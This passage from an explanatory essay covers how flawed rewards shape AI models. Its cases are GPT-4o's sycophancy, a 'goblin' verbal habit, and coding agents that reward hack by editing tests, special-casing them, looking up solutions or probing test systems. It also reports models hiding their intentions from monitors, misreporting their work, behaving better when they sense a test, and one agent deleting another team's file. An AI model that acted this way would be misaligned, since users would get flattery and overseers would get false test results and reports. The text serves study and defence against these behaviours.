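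OpenAI believes that each change looked beneficial alone but that together they weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Suppose, for illustration, that a candid answer scores 0.4 points more than a flattering one, and that each of three changes reduces that lead by 0.15. Any one change leaves the candid answer 0.25 ahead, so testing the changes separately would not reveal the problem. All three together put the flattering answer 0.05 ahead, and training begins to favour it.

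OpenAI promised to treat personality faults as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B test results are good. It also said it would test for sycophancy before launches, give more weight to expert testers and let volunteers try some updates early. In its first, shorter explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily.

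According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the version OpenAI restored was also flattering, but the company did not want to go back further and lose gains in maths, science and coding. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating, and some users complained that it was cold. In October, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

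### Whether approval teaches flattery

People can rate an answer before they see the results of following it. In an experiment with 2,405 people that Myra Cheng and colleagues published in *Science* in March 2026, those who talked once with a flattering AI became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to apologise. They also trusted that AI more and wanted to use it again, as Lee (2026) recounts in *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* ("What is AI flattery?"). Ratings and return visits could therefore both rise while the advice damaged people's relationships. A longer A/B test on the same measures might have favoured HH too.

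Ordinary preference data, however, contain only a weak preference for agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three sets of human comparisons between chatbot answers. People preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one in all three sets, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. Much of this difference came from cases where the user deserved agreement. On false moral or interpersonal claims, the difference ranged from 23.4 points in favour of agreement to 2.3 against.

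In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three sycophancy tests on three open models at each stage of training to find when flattery appears. After supervised fine-tuning, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they would be after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points.

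These results are evidence against human preferences being the main source of flattery in general. They do not rule out the thumbs-up reward as a cause of ChatGPT's flattery, because the models had only 3 to 8 billion parameters and the study did not test a reward based on feedback from ChatGPT's users. They are also compatible with OpenAI's explanation that the main reward had been limiting a tendency the model already had.

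### A reward for nerdiness

The goblins came from a reward with a narrower purpose. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one option, "Nerdy", instructed the model to be playful and undercut pretension. OpenAI trained its models to follow these instructions by rewarding the Nerdy style.

After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that it was overfamiliar, and staff began checking for verbal tics. One researcher had noticed the word "goblin" a few times and asked for it to be included in the check. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increases did not seem alarming at the time.

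With GPT-5.4, the creatures became much more common. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, so these mentions were about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in the rest. Staff then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare training outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs from the same tasks that contained neither. The Nerdy reward tended to score the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

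OpenAI had applied this reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions. Even so, mentions without those instructions rose by nearly the same proportion during training. OpenAI describes a feedback loop:

1. Training rewarded a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers mentioned goblins or gremlins.
3. The model therefore used these words more often in the outputs it produced during training.
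4. Developers used some of its outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning.
5. Imitating those examples made the habit stronger.

The fine-tuning data for the next model, GPT-5.5, contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins. Staff also found mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, as well as frogs, though most of the mentions of frogs were justified.

A small advantage can grow quickly in such a loop. Under the KL penalty used for the Reddit summaries, a score advantage of $\Delta$ multiplies the odds of an answer by $e^{\Delta/\lambda}$. If each new model inherits the last one's habits and trains on the same reward, then after $n$ models

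$$\text{odds}_n = \text{odds}_0 \times e^{n\Delta/\lambda}$$

Suppose mentioning a goblin adds 0.1 to the score and $\lambda$ is also 0.1. The odds of a mention are multiplied by about 2.7 with the first model and by about 20 by the third, so a word that began in one answer in 10,000 ends up in about one in 500. Removing the reward stops this growth, but a model that imitates the old outputs still starts from the higher rate.

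OpenAI therefore retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins even more than GPT-5.4 did without the Nerdy instructions. As a stopgap, developers told it in Codex's instructions not to mention such creatures unless they were clearly relevant. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* notes that this rule, which appeared twice, became public a few days before OpenAI explained it.

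Rogero says the Nerdy reward came from a reward model. OpenAI calls it only a "reward signal" and does not explain how it calculated the scores. The scores may have come from a language model following a written rubric, a method that can also reward something its designers did not ask for.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues showed that rewarding other traits can make a model flatter users more. They had a language model write rubrics for 20 desirable traits, such as empathy, without mentioning flattery. The rubric for supportiveness nevertheless penalised answers that "challenge the user's position". For each trait, they trained one copy of a small model on a rubric that rewarded the trait and another on a rubric that rewarded its opposite. After 1,000 training steps, the first copy agreed inappropriately more often than the second for all 20 traits, with average rates of 39.9% and 36.9% respectively.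 The gap had grown throughout training. The researchers had picked traits likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen traits moved the rate in both directions, so the experiment does not show how common the problem is.

### What OpenAI's accounts can establish

OpenAI can inspect rewards, training data and private conversations that outsiders cannot, so its evidence on the goblins is hard to replace. The concentration of goblins in Nerdy responses is weak evidence that the reward caused them, because instructions to be playful could produce goblins without any reward. The comparison of outputs from the same tasks is better evidence, and shows that the reward favoured mentions of goblins.

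OpenAI reports no experiment in which it trained two versions of a model that differed only in that reward, so it has not established that the reward caused the habit to spread. The parallel rise without the Nerdy instructions would be expected if the habit spread from Nerdy training, but another change that affected all conversations could also have produced it. OpenAI also does not explain why the reward favoured creatures.

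The evidence on GPT-4o is thinner. OpenAI published no measurements, called its explanation an early assessment and said only that each change "may have played a part". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a simpler finding, that the company had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. Nobody can say how much each change contributed without versions of the update that each leave one out.

The two accounts also differ on how much warning OpenAI had. According to the company, its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Three employees told the newspaper that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss that problem in HH. Both statements could be true if the formal test results did not include that discussion. OpenAI has an interest in making the mistake look hard to foresee, so its embarrassing admissions, such as having had no launch test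 for sycophancy, are more credible than its claims about what nobody flagged.

### Checks that might have worked

The thumbs-up reward measured users' approval, as its designers intended, but approval was a poor proxy for good advice. The Nerdy reward was meant to measure a style but also responded to an accidental feature of it, which is a different fault and calls for different checks.

| Check before release | Flattery | Goblins |
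|---|---|---|
| A/B test of ratings and use | Favoured the flattering version | Might miss them, since one goblin can be charming |
| Expert testers | Felt that something was off | Noticed them in GPT-5.5, after it had learned the habit |
| A test written for the fault | Would probably have caught it | Nobody had reason to write one |
| Comparing outputs with high and low rewards | Could have shown that users rewarded flattery | Revealed the cause, but only months later |
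| Comparing word use with the previous model | Might have shown more praise | Would have shown the 175% rise |

Sycophancy was a known risk. OpenAI's guidelines discouraged it, and its competitor Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. The obvious safeguard was therefore to test for sycophancy specifically, ideally on the combined update.

Detecting the goblins required a search for differences that nobody had predicted. Comparing the frequency of thousands of words would produce many false alarms, as running thousands of A/B tests does. Developers would need a stricter significance threshold than the usual 5%, and a person would still have to decide which of the real changes matter.

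### Flattery in current models

Tests from autumn 2026 show that flattery remains common, especially when users persist. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) tested eight widely used models in 390 conversations in which a simulated user pressed for an unjustified answer. Each conversation had five user messages and five replies, and a separate model judged the result. Grok 4.6 failed in 26.2% of the conversations, GPT-6 Astra in 27.4% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 64.4%. About a third of the failures were severe. These figures overstate the rate in everyday use, because the researchers wrote two versions of each scenario and, where possible, kept one that had made another model fail.

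*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) had a simulated user argue with models for up to 25 turns. On 100 questions with a false assumption, GPT-5.6 Terra had endorsed the falsehood in 25% of cases by turn 5 and 65% by turn 25. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 51% to 97%. These totals include a few cases in which the model did not give the correct answer even at the start. Of the failures, 94% came after the first reply, so a test with a single question would have missed most of them. Where the researchers could read a model's reasoning, it often still contained the correct position when the model gave in, so ignorance does not explain those failures.

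Gemini 3.1 Pro was also among the most flattering of ten models in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the least flattering.

Personalisation, which OpenAI offered as part of its response to the GPT-4o episode, can make flattery worse. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a one-paragraph profile of an invented user just before that user's message. Inappropriate agreement rose in every model, by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

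Simple instructions can greatly reduce flattery, but they may make a model colder. When Pulipaka and colleagues told the models to put accuracy first, Gemini 3.8 Flash's failure rate for flattery fell from 64.4% to 7.4%. In a separate set of 110 conversations, the share in which it ignored or mishandled what users had said about their feelings and circumstances rose from 5.5% to 41.8%. A third prompt, which also asked for warmth in proportion to the situation, cut flattery to 24.9% without making the model colder. The researchers had tuned that prompt to their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere. They cite Goodhart's law in advising developers not to use their judge as a reward.

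## Coding agents and their tests: rewards that a program can check

A model cannot use flattery to raise a reward that depends only on whether a program works. For software, developers can use such *verifiable rewards*, which a program called the *verifier* calculates by checking the result. They train *coding agents*, AI models that read, edit and run software, to write code that passes a set of tests. Many of these agents have also learned to pass the tests without completing the assigned task.

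### From a bug report to a reward

The developers of Alibaba's Qwen models describe how they turn old bugs into training tasks in *The Verification Horizon* (2026).

1. A program finds a bug report on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, along with the change that fixed the bug. It separates this change into the repair and the tests that came with it.
2. It restores the software to its state before the repair.
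3. It confirms that the tests fail on the broken version and pass on the repaired one.
4. The agent receives the bug report and the broken software, and works until it submits a repair of its own.
5. The verifier runs the tests. The reward is 1 if they pass and 0 if they don't.

Some tasks have two requirements. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark of long software projects, an agent that has to make code faster receives the reward

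$$r = c \cdot v$$

Here $c$ is 1 if the code still gives correct results and 0 otherwise, and $v$ is 1 if the code beats a set speed and 0 otherwise. Because the two terms are multiplied, speed cannot make up for a wrong result, as it could in a weighted sum.

Step 3 shows only that the tests can distinguish one broken version from one repaired version. The tests may still pass a wrong repair or fail a correct one. The Qwen team found bug reports that relied on private discussions, and tests that required solutions to repeat a spelling mistake from the original code. They built an AI judge to remove such tasks. The judge was worse at deciding whether tests matched an instruction than whether the instruction was clear. Even so, training on the tasks it kept improved results on two of three benchmarks and left the third about the same.

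### What a set of tests leaves open

Suppose an agent has to write a function that reports whether a year is a leap year, and the tests check 2023, 2024 and 2028. All three of these programs pass:

| Program | 2023 | 2024 | 2028 | 1900 | 2032 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct rule: every fourth year, except centuries not divisible by 400 | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Every fourth year | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
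| Yes for 2024 and 2028 only | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The pattern of leap years repeats every 400 years, so a function that identifies them has to get 400 yes-or-no answers right. There are $2^{400}$ possible sets of answers, and each test fixes one answer. Three tests leave $2^{397}$ possibilities, and even 399 tests leave two.

Hiding the tests helps against the third program, because an agent that cannot see which years the tests use cannot list them. Twenty hidden tests on random years from a 400-year span that includes 2024 and 2028 would catch it more than 99% of the time. They would catch the second program only 14% of the time, because it is wrong about three years in 400. Someone who knows the rule about centuries could write a single test that catches it.

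### When the agent can reach the measure

An agent with access to files and the internet can also pass by changing the tests, writing code that recognises them, or looking up the original repair. Changing the tests resembles a teacher altering exam marks, which is the causal form of Goodhart's law. The adversarial form becomes relevant when an agent chooses its actions for their effect on the test result.

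A coding agent can read a test, work out its weakness and exploit it within a single attempt, whereas the CoastRunners boat found its lagoon by trial and error over many runs. Rogero quotes reasoning that OpenAI recorded during training, in which models discussed faking a result so that a check would succeed. Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) gave 13 models tasks with natural opportunities for shortcuts, and the models took them at rates from 0% to 13.9%. Rogero reports that in 72% of the episodes where a model took a shortcut, it gave an explicit rationale, often presenting the shortcut as legitimate problem-solving.

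Blocking one way to cheat can lead an agent to find another. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to cheat on the test.

### Asking agents not to cheat

The simplest remedy is to forbid cheating. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried this in June 2025 by adding different requests to the same task. Rogero reproduces the results:

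| Addition to the instructions | Attempts with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer probably intended | 95% |
| Please do not cheat | 80% |
| Please do not reward hack | 70% |
| The work will help Alzheimer's research, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

Every figure is a multiple of 5%, so each could come from as few as 20 attempts. In that case, chance could explain the differences between the prompts. The table is better evidence that cheating remained common than that any request made it worse.

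A larger test in *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) found a clearer effect. It ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. With no warning, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. The strictest instructions listed forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant failure. They cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, and the cheating that remained shifted from searching the web towards probing the test system. Kouremetis reports that the warnings increased cheating in four models, but each combination of model, task and instructions was run only once, so some of those increases may be chance.

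Prohibitions can also fail during training. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) trained four small open models on coding tasks after giving them information about ways to cheat. All four learned to cheat. Instructions not to cheat delayed and reduced the behaviour but did not prevent it, and one model described its own exploits as measures against reward hacking.

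### Tests that contradict the task

It is often hard to tell whether an agent has cheated or found an unusual solution. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) avoided this problem in *ImpossibleBench* by giving agents tasks they could not pass honestly. They took short programming puzzles from one existing benchmark, LiveCodeBench, and real bugs in large projects from another, SWE-bench, and changed the tests to contradict the written instructions.

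The "one-off" version changed one expected answer. If a function should return 4 for an input of 2, the test might require 5. The "conflicting" version kept the original test and added the false one, so the function had to return both 4 and 5. The instructions told agents to follow the written description and to stop if they found a faulty test, so any agent that passed had broken the instructions.

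GPT-5, then one of the leading models, passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. Agents had more tools on SWE-bench, so task difficulty may not explain the whole gap. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder cheated mainly by editing the tests. OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods, including writing code that treated the tests as special cases.

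The wording of the instructions mattered much more here than in METR's experiment. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time with loose instructions and 1% with the strict ones, which described the situation and what to do. The rate for o3, an earlier OpenAI model, fell from over 85% to 33%. On SWE-bench, stricter wording reduced GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%.

Letting agents end a task by flagging it for a human worked better there. An agent that has to keep submitting until the tests pass can finish an impossible task only by cheating. With the option to flag, GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less.

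### Cheating or a fair reading?

Some apparent cheating may be a reasonable interpretation of an unclear request. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) repeated an experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra played chess against a strong program after being told it was being evaluated on its "ability to play chess". Astra used a chess engine in all 20 games, winning 19 and drawing one, and never mentioned the engine in its final report. But developers train such models to use tools, so Hoang argues that a model's "ability" could include the tools available to it.

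Hoang then added a definition of "your own ability" as what the model could work out through its own knowledge and reasoning. The definition did not mention engines. Astra used no engine in five games and lost them all. Replacing "ability" with "own reasoning" had nearly the same effect, and Astra used an engine in one game out of ten.

This is good evidence that Astra could follow the rule once it was clear, but weaker evidence that the original behaviour was innocent, because the definition may just have made the rule harder to ignore. Hoang found the shortest effective wording by trying 41 versions. A reader, Brendan Long, objected that this is possible only when someone already knows what will go wrong, and that in ordinary use people need the system to do what they meant the first time.

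Ambiguous instructions explain some results better than others. The loosest prompt in ImpossibleBench asked agents to follow the description and pass all the tests. They couldn't do both, so an agent could reasonably have put the tests first. But GPT-5 and o3 still cheated more than 85% of the time when the prompt didn't ask them to pass the tests. In Kouremetis's study, the instruction not to search the internet for a solution was hard to misread.

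The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating when asked, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Even when they described what they had done, they often said the rules allowed it, though they may have misunderstood the rules.

### Training with and without a monitor

The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes how cheating by coding agents grew during training. The Qwen team knew that old GitHub projects could reveal the real repair, but late in training the agents found many new ways to reach it. The team could not cut off internet access, because agents need it for legitimate work such as installing software. Instead, the team blocked commands for fetching the project from GitHub and told the agent why. After inspecting the agents' work by hand, the team reported that this had effectively eliminated reward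 hacking.

A few months later, *The Verification Horizon* reported that such barriers were not enough by themselves. In training data from another model, Qwen-Turbo, 60.0% of all attempts passed. Agents retrieved an existing solution in only 4.3% of attempts, but 72.3% of those passed, so the reward still favoured looking up the answer. Attempts that interfered with the test system passed only 41.5% of the time, but interference may still have helped, since agents may have tried it mainly on bugs they could not fix.

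The team then trained Qwen-Turbo with a monitor that read the record of each attempt, including its commands, files and network use. When an attempt matched a known kind of shortcut, the monitor reduced the reward. An AI reviewer regularly checked recent attempts for new shortcuts, and the team added the recurring ones to the monitor's list. The results below are averages over three benchmarks, and the last row is the sum of the first two.

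| Result | Trained without monitor | Trained with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed without a flagged shortcut | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed with a flagged shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed in total | 68.8% | 61.1% |

A developer who looked only at the tests would have chosen the model trained without the monitor. During that model's training, the test score could keep rising while the share of clean passes fell sharply. Similarly, the predicted reward kept rising for the Reddit summaries that readers liked less.

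The improvement is probably real, but the same monitor was used both to penalise shortcuts and to measure them. If the model had learned a shortcut that wasn't on the monitor's list, tests passed that way would have counted as clean. A separate review of the final model with a different detection method would be better evidence.

### How often current agents cheat

Cheating also makes it hard to know what a model can do. METR measures ability by a *time horizon*, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes about half the time. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that METR's June 2026 estimate for the model ranged from 11.3 to over 270 hours, depending on how METR treated cheating. METR considered none of these figures reliable. It had found more cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had tested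 this way.

An invented example shows why the range can be so wide. Suppose a model honestly completes 45% of the tasks that take people 20 hours or more, and passes another 15% by cheating. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate on these tasks is below 50%, so its horizon is shorter than 20 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 60% even on the longest tasks, and the horizon has to be extrapolated beyond them.

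The newest models appear to cheat less, though some cheat much more than others. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI safety company Gray Swan, reports how often agents cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table's figures for GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4 come from the tracker's page, and the rest come from Faisal (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

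| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Small differences in this table mean little, since Faisal gives a margin of error from 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5. The test covers more than gaming a score. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up shared storage deleted a file another team was still using.

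How often a model cheats depends heavily on the tasks. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) found cheating rates of about 10% for Fable 5.2 and 30% for Opus 5.5 on a different benchmark. Fable 5.2 hardly cheated in most of the environments but cheated often in two.

In an environment where Fable 5.2 did cheat, peralice added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57% to 53%. If Fable 5.2 cheats less when it recognises a test, a low cheating rate on a public benchmark may understate how often it cheats in real work.

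The result comes from a couple of days' work on one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. The added line may also have conveyed to the model what the user cared about, as Hoang's definition did.

A related problem appeared in Anthropic's own tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that Anthropic examined the internal workings of Claude Mythos 5.2 during its audits. In 43% of the transcripts, it found signs that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this affected a choice it made. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. Cheema points out that Anthropic does not estimate how much this changed the model's behaviour, or whether the change was for better or worse.

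### What a flawed reward teaches

According to Rogero, a November 2025 Anthropic study found that learning to reward hack drastically increased a model's other bad behaviour, including deception, interference with monitoring and sabotage of safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks, so a developer who tested the model only in conversation might have thought the problem was solved.

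Minor cheating can also lead to more serious cheating. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* describes a set of 8,993 tasks that vary in how much harm a successful hack would do. After a model learned to imitate hacks that did little harm, it hacked much more often on tasks where a hack would do more harm.

One possible reason is that the model learns to pursue whatever its grader rewards, a tendency called *reward-seeking*. A study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), tested this by changing what models believed about their graders.

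They trained two copies of a model on invented articles and textbooks. For the first copy, these documents said that graders reward a certain coding style, $f$, while users prefer the opposite style. For the second copy, they said the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary coding tasks and calculated the *grader gap*:

$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(\text{copy 1}) - \text{rate}_f(\text{copy 2})$$

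If the first copy uses style $f$ in 75% of its programs and the second uses it in 25%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that ignored both grader and user would have a gap of about zero, and one that followed the user instead of the grader would have a negative gap.

Højmark and colleagues tested versions of o3 saved at different stages of one training run that included no safety training. Later versions sided more with the grader, whether the documents set it against users or against OpenAI's leadership. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, the gaps stayed near zero. Late in training, the model's honesty also depended more on what it believed the grader rewarded. In one test, the model had to promise not to use a forbidden tool that it needed to complete the task.

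The researchers checked the method by applying it to an open model that Redwood Research, a safety research group, had trained to reward hack. Its grader gap was 86 points on one coding style, compared with 33 for the original model. The main result still comes from one run of an older model, and the versions studied had not yet received the safety training given to a released model.

Reward-seeking and reward hacking can occur separately. A model may skip difficult tests out of learned habit, without representing a grader. But a reward-seeking model may behave perfectly when it predicts that a grader will reward good behaviour. Good results on a safety test are therefore less reassuring for a reward-seeking model, because the good behaviour may stop when the model predicts that nobody will grade it.

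Cheating can spread between agents even without further training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents that could see their teammates' work. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too. On a new problem, with no teammates' work to copy, 70% of the agents that had seen one cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. Anyone running many agents together may therefore need to remove rejected cheats from the shared record.

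### Stronger tests and hidden tests

Better tests reduce the number of wrong programs that pass, and keeping agents away from the tests prevents the crudest exploits. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, successful cheating fell almost to zero, but agents also did worse on the original tasks. Letting agents read the tests but not change them restored performance on those tasks, though agents could still write code that treated the test inputs as special cases.

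Developers can use *held-out* tests, a second set that the agent never sees, to check work that has passed the first. A program that memorised the visible answers should fail them. But *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that held-out tests detected few cheats that its other methods missed, while a language model acting as judge was highly effective in clear cases. Held-out tests check what a program does, not how the agent produced it, so they would pass a correct repair copied from the internet. They also may not stay hidden, as METR found when GPT-5.6 Sol used its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's hidden tests.

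Some qualities are hard to test. A web page can run without errors and still look terrible. The Qwen team first had an AI judge score pages from their code and screenshots, but the model being trained learned to get higher scores by writing longer and longer code. A judge that scored a recording of a program clicking through the page gave better results, and the code did not keep getting longer.

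### Watching the agent, or permitting the shortcut

Developers can monitor how an agent works for signs of cheating, but this is less reliable on complicated tasks. AI monitors caught 86–89% of the cheating on ImpossibleBench's short puzzles and 42–65% on its larger projects. Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, and reading it can reveal a plan to cheat. But Rogero warns that if developers penalise a model for the reasoning it writes, it can learn to hide its intentions and cheat anyway. Qwen's monitor penalised actions instead, which are harder to disguise, although a model can still switch to an action that nobody has listed as cheating.

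In *inoculation prompting*, a less obvious remedy, developers tell the model during training that reward hacking is allowed, then withdraw the permission afterwards. Otherwise, each rewarded cheat is an example of successful rule-breaking, and the model may learn to break other rules. The permission makes the cheat an example of following instructions instead. Developers also learn which of their tests are easy to exploit, because the model has no reason to hide its cheating.

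Rogero considers this more successful than earlier remedies at preventing the spread to other bad behaviour. But nobody fully understands why it works, later research has found gaps, and its developers recommend it only alongside other protections. It also leaves the original fault in place, because the reward still goes to code that does not work, so the model gets less practice at writing working code.

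*The Verification Horizon* concludes that no fixed reward can remain effective as models improve, so developers have to keep improving the verifier along with the model. The evidence supports this for the Qwen team's own tasks, where new shortcuts kept appearing, but the general claim goes further than the paper's arguments support. The paper cites Skalse and colleagues' theorem on hackable rewards, which does not show that training will find an exploit. It also cites Rice's theorem, by which no single procedure can decide for every program whether it behaves as required. But a verifier for one task only needs to judge the programs that agents submit for that task, and it can reject any it cannot confirm.

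## Karpathy's autoresearch: an agent that improves code against one metric

An automatic check that is easy to run can also guide an agent that improves someone else's code without being trained itself. In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy, an independent AI researcher and one of OpenAI's founding employees, released a small program called autoresearch. It lets a coding agent experiment overnight on the code that trains a much smaller language model. The agent keeps a change if one number improves and undoes it if not.

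### One file, five minutes, one number

Karpathy's *autoresearch* (2026) has three files that matter. `prepare.py` contains the data, the time limit and the code that scores a model, and nobody changes it. `train.py` contains the model and its training procedure, and it is the only file the agent may edit. `program.md` contains the agent's instructions in plain English, which a person writes and revises. Each experiment has four steps:

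1. The agent edits `train.py`, for example to change the model's size or the way it learns.
2. The new code trains a model from scratch for exactly five minutes.
3. The scoring code measures how well the model predicts text that it did not train on.
4. If the score beats the best so far, the edited file becomes the new starting point. Otherwise the agent restores the previous version.

This allows about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 overnight. Only the instructions protect the score from tampering. Low, who published a walkthrough of the code, was surprised that nothing in the code stops the agent from removing the time limit or altering the scoring function, as coding agents have often altered their tests.

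The score is *validation bits per byte*. A language model reads text in chunks called tokens and gives a probability to each possible next token. If $p_i$ is the probability it gave to the $i$-th token that actually came next, and the text is $B$ bytes long (a byte is about one letter of English), then

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{-\sum_i \log_2 p_i}{B}$$

Lower bits per byte is better, and dividing by bytes makes models with different token lengths comparable. Suppose a model's tokens are four bytes long and it gives each correct token a probability of 1/8. Its loss is 3 bits per token, or 0.75 bits per byte. A model with two-byte tokens that gives each correct token a probability of 1/4 has a loss of only 2 bits per token, but it is worse because that is 1 bit per byte.

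The time limit is part of the objective. A larger model may learn more from each example but process fewer examples in five minutes, so the search favours whatever learns fastest on that computer. Karpathy notes that people with different hardware therefore cannot compare results. The five-minute score is a surrogate for performance after longer training, as two weeks of clicks are for a year's use of a website.

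### Twenty changes out of 700

Kahn (2026) reports in *'The Karpathy Loop'* that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. According to the website AI Productivity, Karpathy had thought the code was already well tuned. One of the agent's discoveries was a missing multiplier that had left the model's attention spread too thinly over the preceding text.

Some of the 20 could have been luck, because the rule keeps any new best score, however small the gain. Suppose that all 700 changes had been worthless and the scores varied only by chance. The hundredth score would still have a 1 in 100 chance of being the best so far. Adding up these chances over the whole search gives

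$$\tfrac{1}{2}+\tfrac{1}{3}+\dots+\tfrac{1}{701} \approx 6.1$$

so the agent would have kept about six useless changes. The better evidence is that Karpathy applied the 20 changes to a larger model and its training became 11% faster. That was a new test, on a model the agent had not tuned.

The agent could edit only one file, so it could find only the improvements that file allowed. *nanochat*, Karpathy's project for training small language models, has a leaderboard for the time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. Just before autoresearch, a change of training data had cut the record by 27%, from 2.76 hours to 2.02. The agent could not have made a change like this, because the rules of autoresearch did not let it alter the data.

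Other people soon applied the loop to their own software. Tobias Lütke, the head of Shopify, an online shopping company, used a variant on Liquid, a program that fills in web page templates. Willison, a software blogger, counted 93 saved changes from about 120 experiments, and the changes made the main steps 53% faster. Each experiment also ran Liquid's existing tests, so speed was the objective and correct output was a constraint.

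### "Any metric you care about"

Karpathy concluded, in a passage Kahn quotes, that "*any* metric you care about that is reasonably efficient to evaluate" can be "autoresearched by an agent swarm". He included metrics with a proxy that is easier to compute, such as the results of training a smaller network.

The AI researcher Jason Wei had made a related claim about training. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, starts from the observation that some solutions are much easier to check than to find, as with a sudoku. His *verifier's law* holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He lists five conditions:

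- *Objective truth*: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- *Speed*: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
- *Scale*: many solutions can go through the check at once.
- *Low noise*: the result of the check follows the quality of the solution as closely as possible.
- *Continuous reward*: the check can rank solutions as better or worse, beyond passing or failing them.

An optimiser can make progress because its attempts can be checked quickly and at scale, and each check returns a continuous reward. Autoresearch gets a graded score every five minutes, which is slower than the few seconds Wei describes but fast enough for hundreds of attempts. People can also make a task easier to check by preparing an answer key or a set of tests beforehand.

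Objective truth and low noise differ from the other conditions because they assume that the score already matches the goal. Without them, the law predicts only that the score will rise. Karpathy makes the same assumption when he writes "you care about", though hardly anyone wants a low number of bits per byte for its own sake.

Neither claim covers goals that nobody can score. Wei gives the example of a new diet of only bison and broccoli, which takes a moment to propose and years to test. The law implies that AI will improve more slowly at such tasks, not that it cannot do them. Language models learned to write good summaries from human comparisons, although no program can verify a summary. Wei's main evidence is that AI has solved most benchmarks that are easy to verify. He also notes that benchmarks that don't meet the first four conditions would struggle to become popular, so there are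 few counterexamples to find.

### Amazon's books: a plateau and a fixation

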